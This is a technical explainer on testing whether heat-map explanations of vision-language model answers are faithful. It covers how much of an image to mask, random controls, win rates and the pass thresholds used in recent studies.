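In this invented example, a VLM can answer only "yes" or "no" to "Is there a tennis racket?" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.90. With the top 20% of patches hidden, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.30. With only those patches kept, it is 0.80.

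| Score | Calculation | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability drop, or comprehensiveness | 0.90 − 0.30 | 0.60 | Hiding these patches together made "yes" much less likely. |
| Log-probability drop | ln(0.90 / 0.30) | 1.10 nats | "Yes" became a third as likely. |
| Answer flip, top 20% hidden | 0.30 is below 0.50 | Yes | The model would have answered "no". |
| Sufficiency | 0.90 − 0.80 | 0.10 | These patches alone nearly restored the original probability. |
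| Answer flip, only top 20% kept | 0.80 is above 0.50 | No | The model still answers "yes" from these patches. |

With four options instead of two, the first flip would be uncertain, because an answer with a probability of 0.30 can still be more likely than each of the other three.

The areas need more points. Suppose further masking gives these probabilities of "yes":

| Share of patches, from the top | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
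|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Kept | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of 0.244 and an insertion area of 0.786. These areas support the claim that the ranking as a whole puts influential patches near the top. They are useful for comparing two maps of the same answer, but the single 20% mask is a better test of whether the answer needed the cited evidence.

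At most, masking can show that this answer needed something in the top 20% of patches, given the way they were hidden, and only if hiding a random 20% does not have a similar effect. It cannot show that the answer needed the racket, because the top 20% might also include the player's hand and part of the net, and masking them all at once does not separate their effects. The narrower claim requires hiding the racket alone.

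The sufficiency score counts for something here because the probability of "yes" is only 0.10 when everything is hidden.

### VTRACE and the officer's cap

VTRACE, a method Yuan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is a good example of current practice. It addresses the problem of written reasoning described above, in which the image influences the words and the words influence the answer.

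VTRACE first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one and puts these estimates in a matrix W, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1. Multiplying W by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, multiplying again gives those that pass through two, and so on. With the default setting, in which long paths count as much as short ones, the sum over all paths has an exact solution:

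$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself because tokens can influence only later tokens.

In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the decisive evidence is a police officer's cap, which influences the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The patch showing the cap ranks 164th of 176 if the method counts only direct contributions, 51st if it follows the single strongest path, and 2nd if it adds up all paths.

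Hiding the top 20% of patches, or 35 patches, would cover the cap under the all-paths map but leave it visible under the other two. The strongest-path map would not reach it until 29% of the patches were hidden. If the answer survived masking under either of those two maps, the right conclusion would be that the map had ranked the evidence too low, not that the model had ignored the cap. The ranks don't prove that the cap was decisive either. Hiding only that patch and scoring the answer again would test this directly.

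To compare VTRACE with seven other methods, Yuan and colleagues had a VLM reason through questions from six benchmarks, mostly on mathematics, puzzles and college subjects. They froze each response and then masked the input in up to 20 steps. In the image-only setting they ranked and masked patches alone. In the joint setting, patches and question words competed in a single ranking. On average, VTRACE changed the areas as follows:

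| Setting | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | up 6.8% | down 9.3% |
| Image and text jointly | up 7.1% | down 18.0% |

These are relative changes. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, the joint deletion area was 0.178 for VTRACE and 0.241 for the next best method. On MMStar, a more general benchmark, the figures were 0.180 and 0.204. VTRACE beat every other method on all six benchmarks in both settings, and removing the multi-path step eliminated most of its advantage, so tracing indirect paths seems to produce better rankings.

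Part of the joint result is less independent of the test. To put image and text scores on the same scale, VTRACE hides all the image tokens, then all the question tokens, then both, and measures the drop in the log-probability of the response. The test uses a similar quantity. But this step gives only a small advantage. In the paper's ablation test, removing it raises the joint deletion area from 0.187 to 0.200 and does not change the image-only result.

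A good area under the curve in this study also doesn't show that a response depended much on the image, because Yuan and colleagues rescale every curve to run from 1 for the full input to 0 for the fully masked one. If blurring the entire picture lowers the typical token's probability only from 0.80 to 0.78, a map could still earn an excellent score after rescaling for finding the patches behind this tiny change. They also replace each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, which hides any recovery when more of the image disappears. Both choices are reasonable for ranking methods against one another, but a claim about a single answer should rely on the unscaled drop.

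Finally, the score covers the whole response, including the reasoning. It may fall because the model can no longer predict its own description of the cap, even if the final answer is as likely as before.

### Closed models

Fixed-response scoring requires access to the probability a model assigns to supplied text. Many people use VLMs through commercial interfaces that return only an answer. Some interfaces also provide token probabilities, which *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses to measure log-probability drops in text-only models. But an interface that provides probabilities only for newly generated text cannot be used to score the original answer on a masked image.

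For short answers, repeated sampling can replace probabilities. This means asking the same question many times with random sampling switched on and counting the answers. In the worked example, 20 runs on each version of the image would produce about 18 "yes" answers before masking and 6 after. The estimated drop would be 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.12, which is precise enough. Smaller effects need more runs. Telling 0.98 from 0.95, as in the match photograph, would take about 300 runs on each version to make the difference twice its standard error.

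In *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025) counted answer flips across many images. They tested four models, two of them closed, on 1,611 questions about images with marked relevant regions. They counted a flip whenever the similarity in meaning between the old and new answers fell below 0.90.

| Closed model | Flips, relevant region masked | Flips, random region masked |
|---|---|---|
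| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.8% | 26.7% |

The gap between the columns is about twice as large for Gemini as for GPT-4o. The first column alone would make GPT-4o look more dependent on the relevant regions, but most of its flips also occur when the mask covers something irrelevant. Because the threshold is so strict, some flips are probably just rewordings. The instruction for the short answer also changed slightly between the original and masked runs, which may have added more.

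The written reasoning was even noisier. Chaturvedi and colleagues counted an image as disrupted if any step of the reasoning changed noticeably. For Gemini, this happened on 79.1% of images with the relevant region masked and 79.0% with a random region masked, so the measure could not distinguish the two kinds of masking. Using a fixed response avoids this kind of noise.

For open-ended answers, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, measure the change in meaning over several samples. Their method, Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS), uses an image generator to remove one object from a scene. The VLM describes the original five times and the edited version five times. A separate language model turns each description into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all 25 pairs:

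$$\mathrm{CSS}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(d_j), E(d'_k)\big), \qquad N = 5$$

Here o is the object, d<sub>j</sub> and d′<sub>k</sub> are descriptions before and after its removal, and E turns a description into a vector. Wen and colleagues applied this to 19 open and closed models, using 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions, to compare the models with people. The same procedure could test an explanation by removing the object it cites, then each of the others in turn, and checking whether the cited one produces the largest change.

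CSS would be above zero even if nothing were masked, because two sets of five descriptions of the same unaltered image also differ. If that difference averaged 0.15, a score of 0.18 would mean very little. This is less of a problem for ranking objects within one scene than for claiming that a particular object mattered. A large score also shows only that the descriptions changed, perhaps only because the model stopped mentioning an object that is no longer there. Asking the model a specific question is a better way to test the basis for its answer than asking for descriptions.

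Another approach is to do the scoring with an open model. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes a fixed answer from a closed language model, alters the input, and measures how the answer's probability changes in a smaller open model. This avoids the noise of regenerated text and requires fewer calls to the closed model. But the result shows what the open model relies on to predict the answer, and the closed model may have relied on something else. The method can suggest which regions to mask, but a high-confidence claim about the closed model still requires running that model on the masked image.

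## How much of the evidence should be masked?

Hiding the top of a ranking requires choosing the masked fraction, k, which is the share of patches or words to hide. The result can depend on this choice. If k is too small, the model may give the same answer because enough evidence is still visible, while if k is too large, the answer may change because the mask also removes a lot besides the cited evidence.

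A common choice is 20%. This is a convention. No recognised standard sets it, and the published reasons for it are thin.

### Fractions in use

Text researchers have picked very different cutoffs. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists several. One study took the six highest-scoring words and another took one or two. A third counted every word with a score above 0.1, and a fourth took 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence length. Some of these choices suited their purpose. For example, the study that took one or two words was looking for specific shortcut cues in a controlled experiment.

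*ERASER* removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results, to avoid relying on one value. Percentages make sense there because the average document length ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to 4,761 in another. But they don't make the datasets fully comparable, since 1% is 48 tokens at the longer length and less than one token at the shorter. A second rule in *ERASER* sets the number of tokens, k, for each dataset to the average length of the passages that people marked as evidence.

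The clearest defence of 20% comes from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a study of text-only language models. They tried values from 10% to 50% and call 20% a "middle ground". However, their k is the share of tokens they keep. They remove the other 80% and measure how much of the original prediction remains, which tests sufficiency. Their choice therefore does not directly support hiding the top 20% of an image to test necessity.

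Studies of VLMs also mask different amounts. *AnswerMap* greys out 12.5% of the image, while Mann and colleagues mask 30% of the patches. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, which introduces the ERCR method, uses 10%, 20% and 30%. It argues that small masks test whether the ranking put the right regions first. With larger masks, the result may depend more on the size of the mask, the unnatural look of the image or how little further the score can fall.

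The table compares ERCR with two other methods, CAM and TAM, on Qwen2-VL-2B. It shows how much the log-probability of words that name objects, in nats, drops when the top regions are hidden and rises when they are restored.

| Share of image | CAM, hidden | TAM, hidden | ERCR, hidden | CAM, restored | TAM, restored | ERCR, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.871 | 0.942 | 1.205 | 1.786 | 2.000 | 2.209 |
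| 20% | 1.540 | 1.587 | 1.885 | 2.451 | 2.575 | 2.704 |
| 30% | 1.964 | 2.182 | 2.403 | 2.736 | 2.792 | 2.825 |

The restoration columns support the argument for small masks. ERCR's lead over CAM shrinks from 0.42 nats at 10% to 0.09 at 30%, because by 30% all three methods have restored most of what the model needs. In the hiding columns, ERCR's lead grows slightly instead.

The three methods rank in the same order whether 10%, 20% or 30% is masked, in both tests and on all four models in the study. But the fraction makes a large difference to a claim about how much the evidence mattered. Hiding ERCR's top regions cut the probability of a typical word to about 30% of its original value with 10% masked, 15% with 20% masked and 9% with 30% masked. A rule that required the probability to fall to a fifth of its original value would fail the same map at 10% and pass it at 20%.

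The paper also gives a mathematical reason for small masks: the effect of a small enough change follows the gradient. This is less convincing, because a mask that covers 10% of an image is small in area but completely changes the pixels underneath.

*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) tests heat maps for six VLMs by masking from 0% to 90% of the image in steps of 10 percentage points and taking the area under the curve. This avoids choosing one k, but large masks dominate the score because two thirds of the range lies above 30%. In *ERASER*, four of the five levels are at or below 20%, so averaging over its levels can measure something quite different.

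### What a 20% mask hides

A 336×336-pixel image cut into 14×14-pixel patches has 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all, so a 20% mask hides 115 of them. Suppose the model is again asked whether there is a tennis racket, it answers "yes", and the heat map ranks the racket's patches above all others.

If the racket fills 12 patches, the mask hides the racket and 103 other patches. If the answer flips to "no", hiding any of those other patches may have caused the change, and hiding the racket alone might not have changed the answer.

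A random mask of 115 patches can't separate the effect of the racket from the effect of the other 103 patches, because on average it would cover only two or three of the racket's patches and about 21 of the others.

If the racket fills 230 patches, the mask hides only half of it. People can recognise half a racket, and a VLM probably can too, so its answer is likely to stay the same. The check would then reject a correct map.

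In both cases one of the two possible outcomes is still informative:

| Size of racket | What the mask hides | If the answer flips | If the answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 patches (2%) | The racket and 103 other patches | Unclear, because something else under the mask may have mattered | Good evidence that the answer did not need the racket |
| 115 patches (20%) | The racket and nothing else | Evidence that the answer needed the racket | Evidence that it did not |
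| 230 patches (40%) | Half of the racket | Good evidence that the answer needed the racket | Unclear, because half of the racket was visible |

A mask that is too large makes it easy to confirm a false claim of necessity. For a high-confidence claim, this is a greater concern than a mask that is too small, which makes it easy to reject a true claim.

The evidence for an answer often takes up little of the image. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) sorts 4,370 questions from TextVQA by the size of the box around the text that contains the answer. The box takes up less than 0.5% of the image for 773 questions, between 0.5% and 5% for 2,411, and at least 5% for 1,186. A mask that covers 20% of the image is therefore more than four times as large as the box for about 73% of the questions.

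*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) provides a more controlled example, with a benchmark that includes 60 pairs of images in which one image makes a request safe and the other makes it unsafe. The two images differ only in one edited region, so that region accounts for the whole difference between the correct verdicts. It covers between 0.36% and 17.6% of the image. The median is 2.65%, equal in area to about 15 patches on a 576-patch grid. A 20% mask would be larger than every region in the set.

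Given these sizes, a 20% mask will often hide far more than the object an explanation names. That doesn't prove 20% is too much for a particular answer, since the model may have relied on something other than that object.

### A case where the fraction hardly mattered

Large masks can still work well for less specific claims. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs images that contradict common sense, each with a sentence to complete. One image shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Common sense suggests "moon" and the picture suggests "sun".

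Ortu and colleagues tested the model LLaVA-NeXT on 436 examples in which, given only the text, it scored the commonsense word higher than the word matching the picture. With the image added, the commonsense word scored higher in only 27% of them. To find the image patches responsible for this change, they selected the 20 attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) that most favoured the word matching the picture. They ranked the patches by the attention weights those heads gave them, then replaced the visual tokens of the top patches with zeros.

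Removing the top 10% to 30% of patches sharply raised the share of examples in which the commonsense word won, and the share eventually levelled off at around 80%. Removing the same number of random patches made little difference, and removing patches chosen by gradients had an effect in between.

This is good evidence that the picture influenced these answers mainly through a fairly small part of it, and any fraction in that range would have led to the same conclusion. The result doesn't show that 20% is the right fraction for other questions, or which object within the top patches changed the answer. In the examples that Ortu and colleagues inspected, though, the patches often fell on the odd thing in the picture.

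In about a fifth of the examples, the word that matched the picture still scored higher than the competing word after the curve had levelled off. This may be because Ortu and colleagues removed the tokens after encoding, which can leave some information about the sun in the remaining tokens.

### Verdicts that reverse

In other studies, the conclusion depends heavily on k. An appendix to Basu and Chakraborty's paper repeats their test at five fractions on German and French text. They report a win rate, the percentage of cases in which an explanation's top-ranked tokens preserve the prediction better than an equal number of random tokens, so 50% is no better than chance. The table shows results for two language models, GPT-2 and LFM2.

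| Share of tokens kept | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, German, attention | 47.2% | 52.7% | 57.0% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-2, German, gradient | 54.5% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 42.0% |
| LFM2, French, attention | 76.6% | 64.0% | 66.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| LFM2, French, gradient | 60.2% | 66.9% | 71.8% | 75.3% | 78.1% |

For GPT-2 in German, gradient explanations beat chance when 10% of the evidence is masked, and attention explanations don't. At 50%, both results reverse, and the gap is 24.6 percentage points. Someone who tested only one of these fractions would have recommended the wrong method for the other.

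The French results for LFM2 are more reassuring because both methods beat chance at every masking fraction k. But which method is better still depends on k. Attention leads at 10%, gradient leads at 20% and 30%, and attention leads again from 40% upward.

Some of this movement is probably noise. For LFM2 in German, attention's win rate goes from 42.2% to 52.3%, then 46.1%, 49.3% and 55.2%, and there is no obvious reason for the true value to cross 50% three times. The steady rise in the first row of the table is harder to dismiss as noise. Settings other than k also seem to matter, because at the same 20%, the win rate for GPT-2's attention explanations in French is 49.0% in this appendix but no higher than 23.9% in the main results.

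### Other ways to choose

The most direct approach is to run the check at several masking fractions and report all the results. On the 576-patch image, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% would be 12, 29, 58, 115 and 173 patches. Random masks of each size show how much of the effect comes from hiding that many patches, regardless of which ones. If masking the top-ranked patches has a much larger effect than masking random ones at every fraction, the claim doesn't depend on a lucky choice of how many patches to mask. If the effect appears only at 30%, the cited evidence may be much broader than the explanation suggests.

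When the explanation names an object, the object's size is a better guide to how much to mask than any percentage. To test "the answer needed the racket", one should hide only the racket's 12 patches. This tests the claim about the racket but not the heat map. To test the map, one can hide its 12 highest-ranked patches and see whether that has a similar effect. *ERASER*'s second rule also bases the amount on the size of the evidence, but it uses one average for a whole dataset, so it would still mask the wrong amount when the evidence is unusually large or small.

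Sizing the mask this way requires a person or another model to outline the object. It also assumes that the explanation corresponds to an object. If the map highlights a patch of sky and a bit of fence, there is no obvious object to measure.

Another option is to hide patches in order until the answer flips and report how many it took. *ERASER* mentions an early version of this for text, by Serrano and Smith (2019), and notes that it takes more computation. The count is often more informative than the result of a single mask. Suppose the probability of "yes" falls in a straight line from 0.90 with nothing hidden to 0.30 with 20% of the patches hidden. The answer flips when about 13% are hidden, which is 77 patches. If the racket filled the first 12, the model was still answering "yes" after the whole racket was hidden, and you could not have learned this from a single 20% mask.

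Nearly any answer that depends on the image will flip if enough of the image is masked, so the flip point means little unless it is compared with the flip points for random masking orders. It also depends on how confident the model was before masking.

The flip point is not necessarily the smallest mask that flips the answer, because the map may have ranked the patches badly. Finding a smaller one requires a search. Wahba and colleagues describe EAGLE, a method that looks for necessary or sufficient regions by adding them one at a time, and point out that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of regions. If each step tries every remaining region, a complete search over 576 patches takes 166,176 model runs, while a search over 64 larger regions takes 2,080.

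### Letting the map set the fraction

Kamp and colleagues propose a dynamic k, derived from the attribution scores. They object that a fixed k can exclude a word that scores almost as high as the last one included, or include low-scoring words just to reach k. Their method selects each word that scores higher than both of its neighbours and the sentence's average.

Dynamic k was tested on sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens, in which people had highlighted the words that mattered to them, about 4 tokens on average. Dynamic k averaged between 4.5 and 7.3 for the two attribution methods whose averages are reported. Some methods agreed more with the rest under dynamic k than under a fixed k, especially a fixed k of one to three.

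However, methods can agree without being faithful, and Kamp and colleagues did not test whether hiding the selected words changed the model's output. According to *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), which refines dynamic k, a high k artificially boosts agreement by including unimportant tokens. For example, two methods that both select every word agree perfectly.

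Dynamic k also seems poorly suited to masking images because it skips high-scoring neighbours of a peak, treating them as part of the same signal. In a photograph, this could mean hiding one patch in the middle of the racket and leaving the patches around it visible. Hiding every patch above a threshold would make more sense. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* rejects a threshold on its own because it lets in groups of neighbouring words, but a mask needs to cover such groups.

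If each map sets its own k, a method that spreads high scores over half the image hides half the image, and it may produce a larger drop for that reason alone. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found an example of this problem in text. An existing sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so methods that give high scores keep more words.

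On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, compared with about 20 for typical gradient methods. The random scores did better on the test than six of the seven real attribution methods, which is absurd for a measure of faithfulness. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score s<sub>i</sub> to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

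$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

When the test was repeated for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 on the same kind of reviews, random scores came last for both language models.

When every method uses the same k, each hides the same number of patches. The correction matters when the fraction masked depends on the explanation map. A researcher can still use this kind of dynamic k to test one explanation, but should compare the resulting drop with the drop from random masks of the same size, not with that of another method that hid more patches.

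Huang and Chan's sweep also shows that testing only one fraction can mislead. Most of the attribution methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained, so a test that kept only 20% would have suggested that most of them were no better than chance. It is unclear whether they failed to beat random scores at smaller fractions because the models needed the surrounding context or because the methods had put the top words in the wrong order.

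### Choosing k before seeing the results

Since results vary with k, a researcher who tries several values and reports the most favourable one can make a poor explanation look good. Suppose a map is no better than random and a check at one fraction wrongly passes it 5% of the time. If the researcher tries m fractions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

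$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m$$

If a researcher tests several masking fractions at the 5% significance level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23% for five fractions and 40% for ten. The results are not independent, because the top 20% of patches includes the top 10%. The true rate for five fractions is therefore probably below 23%, but still above the 5% that the researcher would report.

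The choice of how much to mask can be abused in either direction. A supporter of GPT-2's attention explanations in German could cite a win rate of 66.6%, and a critic could cite 47.2%. Both numbers are real, but readers can't tell from either one alone whether the writer picked it because of the result.

The simplest safeguard is to write down k before running the check. If no sensible value is known, the researcher can try several on one set of images, choose one, and then run the check on different images.

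Researchers can also search over k, as long as the error rate accounts for the search. With five fractions, testing each at the 1% level instead of 5% keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%. A less conservative method is to apply the same search to random rankings. The researcher tests each random ranking at all five fractions, keeps its best result, and checks whether the map's best result beats most of these. Basu and Chakraborty apply a statistical correction for testing many examples, but this does not account for choosing a fraction after seeing the results.

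A rule set in advance can give a different k for each image. For example, "hide exactly the patches that the named object covers" could hide 12 patches in one photograph and 230 in another, and researchers still couldn't adjust the mask once they knew the answer.

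## How large must the effect be to count?

Suppose a researcher fixes k at 20%, hides the patches that a heat map ranks highest, and sees the probability of "yes" fall from 0.90 to 0.30. If hiding a random 20% of the patches lowers the probability to 0.35, the map's ranking accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.60 drop. Any mask does some damage, because it cuts through objects, removes context and gives the model an unusual picture. In the tests of closed models described earlier, masking a random region changed 58% of GPT-4o's answers.

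A drop therefore means little without a random control. The part of the drop attributable to the ranking is the drop for the top-ranked patches minus the random drop. Here that is 0.60 − 0.55, or 0.05. If the random masks had left the probability at 0.82, the random drop would have been 0.08 and the difference 0.52.

### What the control has to match

The control should hide as much as the real mask. Matching the number of hidden units ensures this when they are patches of equal size, but may not with other units. Yan and colleagues compare their top-ranked document excerpts with the same number of random ones, but an image excerpt takes up hundreds of tokens and a text excerpt only a few dozen. Their first-ranked excerpt is on average 1.94 times the mean size, so the real mask usually hides more than the control. This probably matters little in their data, because the measured effect of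 hiding an excerpt hardly correlates with its size.

The shape of the mask matters too. A block of 115 patches can cover a whole racket, while 115 scattered patches leave part of every large object visible. Scattered patches are therefore too weak a control for a map whose top patches form a clump. A fairer control moves a mask of the same shape to other places in the image.

The mask's position matters because photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so a mask in a corner may hide only sky. Xiong and colleagues control for position when testing MedFocus, their method for explaining answers about chest X-rays. MedFocus blacks out a box around one anatomical region at a time and selects the region whose removal hurts the answer most. As a control, they black out a box of the same size, reflected through the centre of the image. The original answer's probability averaged 0.22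 with the selected region hidden and 0.57 with the control box hidden. A box over one lung will often land on the other lung when reflected, so the control may also hide relevant evidence. That would shrink the gap, which makes the result more convincing.

The control may also overlap with the evidence. A random half of the input contains, on average, half of the top-ranked units. In Yan and colleagues' audio tests on one model, raising the hidden share from 20% to 50% increased the drop for top-ranked seconds from 0.144 to 0.208 nats per token. The drop for random seconds grew more, from 0.075 to 0.149, so the difference shrank. Xiong and colleagues avoid this overlap by keeping the control away from the evidence, but that makes the control easier to beat.

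### A randomisation test

Basu and Chakraborty turn the comparison into a formal test in *ICE*, their study of text-only models. Since they keep the top-ranked words instead of hiding them, they measure how much of the original score survives:

$$R(r) = \frac{s(r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here s(x) is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, s(r) is the score when only the words r remain, and s(∅) is the score on an empty input. A value of 1 means the remaining words preserve the full score, and 0 means they score no higher than an empty input.

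In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. It gives 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 when the input is empty. The score retained is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. The test then draws M random sets containing the same number of words, calculates the score retained for each, and reports a win rate, an effect size and a p-value:

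$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\#\{R_i < R\}}{M}, \qquad d = \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\text{SD}_{\text{random}}}, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \#\{R_i \geq R\}}{M + 1}$$

The effect size d measures how far the explanation is ahead of the random sets, in standard deviations of the random sets' results. The p-value is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen set would do at least as well as the explanation.

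Basu and Chakraborty give an example in which the two cited words beat 46 of 50 random sets, and they call this 92% win rate strong faithfulness. By their own formula, p = (1 + 4) / 51, or about 0.10, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The explanation would need at least 49 wins to get below it. Even 50 wins out of 50 give p = 1/51, or about 0.02, so a claim at the 1% level needs at least 99 random sets.

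The sentence is also too short for this test. Five words make only ten pairs, so the cited pair should turn up about five times in 50 random draws, and each tie raises the p-value. Even the best pair should have a p-value of about 0.12 on average. Images don't have this problem because there are so many ways to choose 115 patches out of 576 that a random draw is very unlikely to match the cited set.

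A high win rate is also possible even when the advantage is tiny. If the cited words retain 0.79 and every random set retains 0.78, the win rate is 100%. The effect size doesn't fully solve this, because it becomes large whenever the random results barely vary. The retained score needs to appear alongside the win rate and effect size.

Comparison with random sets revealed failures that a raw score would have hidden. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models on four English datasets with two kinds of explanation, for a total of 56 combinations. With the other words deleted, 18 of the 56 had a win rate below 50%, worse than chance. Fourteen of the 18 were gradient explanations. In some film reviews, the gradient method ranked "a" first, ahead of words like "gorgeous", and lost to every random set.

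However, the figure of 18 needs some care because about half of the combinations would fall below 50% if all the explanations were random. Six of the 18 are within three percentage points of 50%, and the published intervals for other low win rates extend about five points either way. Only two are below 40%. The clearest failure is GPT-2's gradient explanations on pairs of sentences, at 29.5%.

### Lift and evidence margins

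Yan and colleagues define "lift" as the drop from hiding top-ranked units minus the drop from hiding the same number of random ones. The table shows the drops used to calculate lift for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in nats per token.

| Input | Amount hidden | Drop, top-ranked | Drop, random | Lift | Questions with positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 20% of seconds | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 73% |
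| Audio | 20% of seconds | 0.144 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 75% |
| Documents | 2 of 15 excerpts | 0.423 | 0.076 | 0.348 | 95% |

In audio, hiding random seconds produced more than half the drop that hiding the top-ranked seconds did. In video, hiding the top-ranked seconds had five times the effect of hiding random ones, but both effects were small. A strong claim needs an effect that is both large in itself and well above chance.

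The lift also varies with the random draws used for the control. Yan and colleagues used three draws per question. When they repeated the evaluation with new draws, the audio lift was 0.077 instead of 0.069, although the drop for the top-ranked seconds was identical.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) builds a similar comparison into training, to reward a VLM for correct answers that depend on the right part of the image. It takes a region Ω that probably contains the evidence and replaces its visual tokens with the average of their neighbours. It then does the same to other regions of equal area elsewhere in the picture. If s is the drop in the answer's log-probability, the evidence margin is

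$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega) - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops for the other regions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

The average margin was 0.268 with boxes around relevant objects, but only 0.015 with a box around a random object as the supposed evidence, so masking alone doesn't produce a large margin. In another test with harder controls, the signal was 1.534 for the evidence region, 0.520 for the same region shifted, 0.319 for an object of the wrong category and 0.566 for a random region. The wrong-category control is worth copying because hiding a different object shows whether the answer is sensitive to losing any object at all, whereas a random patch may be empty background.

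These are averages, and the relevant region had a larger effect than the random ones in only 63.6% of cases. The margin can also exaggerate small effects because it divides by the spread of the controls. Suppose hiding the racket lowers the log-probability by 0.010, while the controls lower it by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The racket's effect is then nine standard deviations above the control average and the margin is almost exactly 1, but hiding the racket makes the answer only 1% less likely.

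### One random draw is not enough

A weak control can mislead badly, as research on attention heads shows. Some researchers look for "visual heads", the heads that attend most to the relevant part of a picture, and then intervene on them to see whether they matter. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) used different versions of this method to choose 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, and compared each set with random heads from the same layers.

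One of their interventions is steering, which forces the heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. The score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the correct picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. The 12 chosen sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. A researcher who used only one random set for comparison could therefore have reached almost any conclusion. Kadir and Sonntag report that two other papers from 2026 used only one.

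One of the chosen sets of heads had a steering score of 0.148, with a 95% interval from 0.114 to 0.183, but the 20 random sets it was compared with averaged 0.147. Although the score is reliably above zero, it is not good evidence that the chosen heads matter, because random heads score about the same.

The result also depended on how the random sets were matched. None of the 12 chosen sets had a clearly larger steering effect than random heads from the same layers. When the random heads were also matched on attention to images, four of the 12 had a larger effect than all 20 of their controls. Kadir and Sonntag recommend drawing many random sets matched on both layer and attention to images, and reporting where the chosen set ranks among them.

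Their other intervention, which stops the heads from attending to the image at all, gave a much clearer result. Two sets of heads scored 0.116 and 0.126, while the 250 random sets compared with each averaged about zero. Kadir and Sonntag also tried masks designed to do general damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads, and none scored above 0.025. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the two sets' high scores.

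### Fixed pass marks

Some researchers set a fixed threshold instead. The strictest common threshold requires the answer to flip. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) use both this and a looser threshold in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*. GPT-4o labelled network messages, given as text, as normal or critical and cited the parts of each message that supported the label. The cited parts pass the looser threshold if removing them either flips the label or lowers the model's stated confidence by at least a tolerance ε. At ε = 0, even unchanged confidence passes. Because the pass rate depends so much on ε, Kong and colleagues sensibly report it for a range of values.

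Removing the cited parts flipped 73% of labels. Confidence fell by an average of 0.084 with one part removed, 0.148 with two and 0.200 with three. Each message has only six fields, so removing three leaves half a message. No control removed randomly chosen fields, so the larger falls could mean that each cited part contributed to the label, or only that more of the message was missing.

Xiong and colleagues use a ratio. For each region c, MedFocus adds up the drops in log-probability over all T tokens of the original answer, counting any rise as zero:

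$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\ \ln p(y_t \mid x) - \ln p(y_t \mid x \setminus c)\big), \qquad r_c = e^{-\Delta_c}$$

If r<sub>c</sub> stays at or above 0.75 for every region and every predefined group of regions, MedFocus concludes that none of them drives the answer. A region's r<sub>c</sub> falls below 0.75 when its summed drop exceeds about 0.29 nats (−ln 0.75).

The marks can disagree even for a one-word answer. In this table, ε is 0.10.

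| Probability of "yes", before and after | Answer flip | Flip, or drop of at least 0.10 | Ratio below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.98 to 0.70 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 to 0.78 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | Yes | Yes | No |

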